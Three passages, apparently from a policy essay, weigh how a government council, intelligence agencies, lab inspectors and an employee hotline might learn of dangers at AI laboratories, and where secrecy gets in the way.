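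It would do much less for the public. The assessment would be secret, and participants would sign secrecy agreements. A laboratory might then hesitate to publish its own evidence for fear of revealing something it had heard at a meeting. The companies would also have a say in how the government described their failures. An independent member with the right to ask for publication, or a rule that every assessment comes with a public summary, would reduce both problems.

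The NSA could withhold its best evidence from the council. It might reasonably say that it couldn't describe a wiretap in a foreign laboratory to executives from competing companies, some of which employ foreign engineers. The council would then discuss what the companies already knew, while sightings that only an agency could make would stay within a smaller group. A duty to report every possible sighting to the responsible White House official, even if the rest of the council couldn't hear about it, would at least inform someone who didn't control the source.

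Wasil and colleagues also suggested putting government inspectors inside the laboratories and staffing a hotline with AI experts. In their imagined emergency, worried employees see the danger but don't know whom to call. A hotline could bring officials an early sighting they would otherwise miss, from someone who has no secret surveillance to protect. The caller could also tell a newspaper, so officials couldn't count on keeping the sighting secret.
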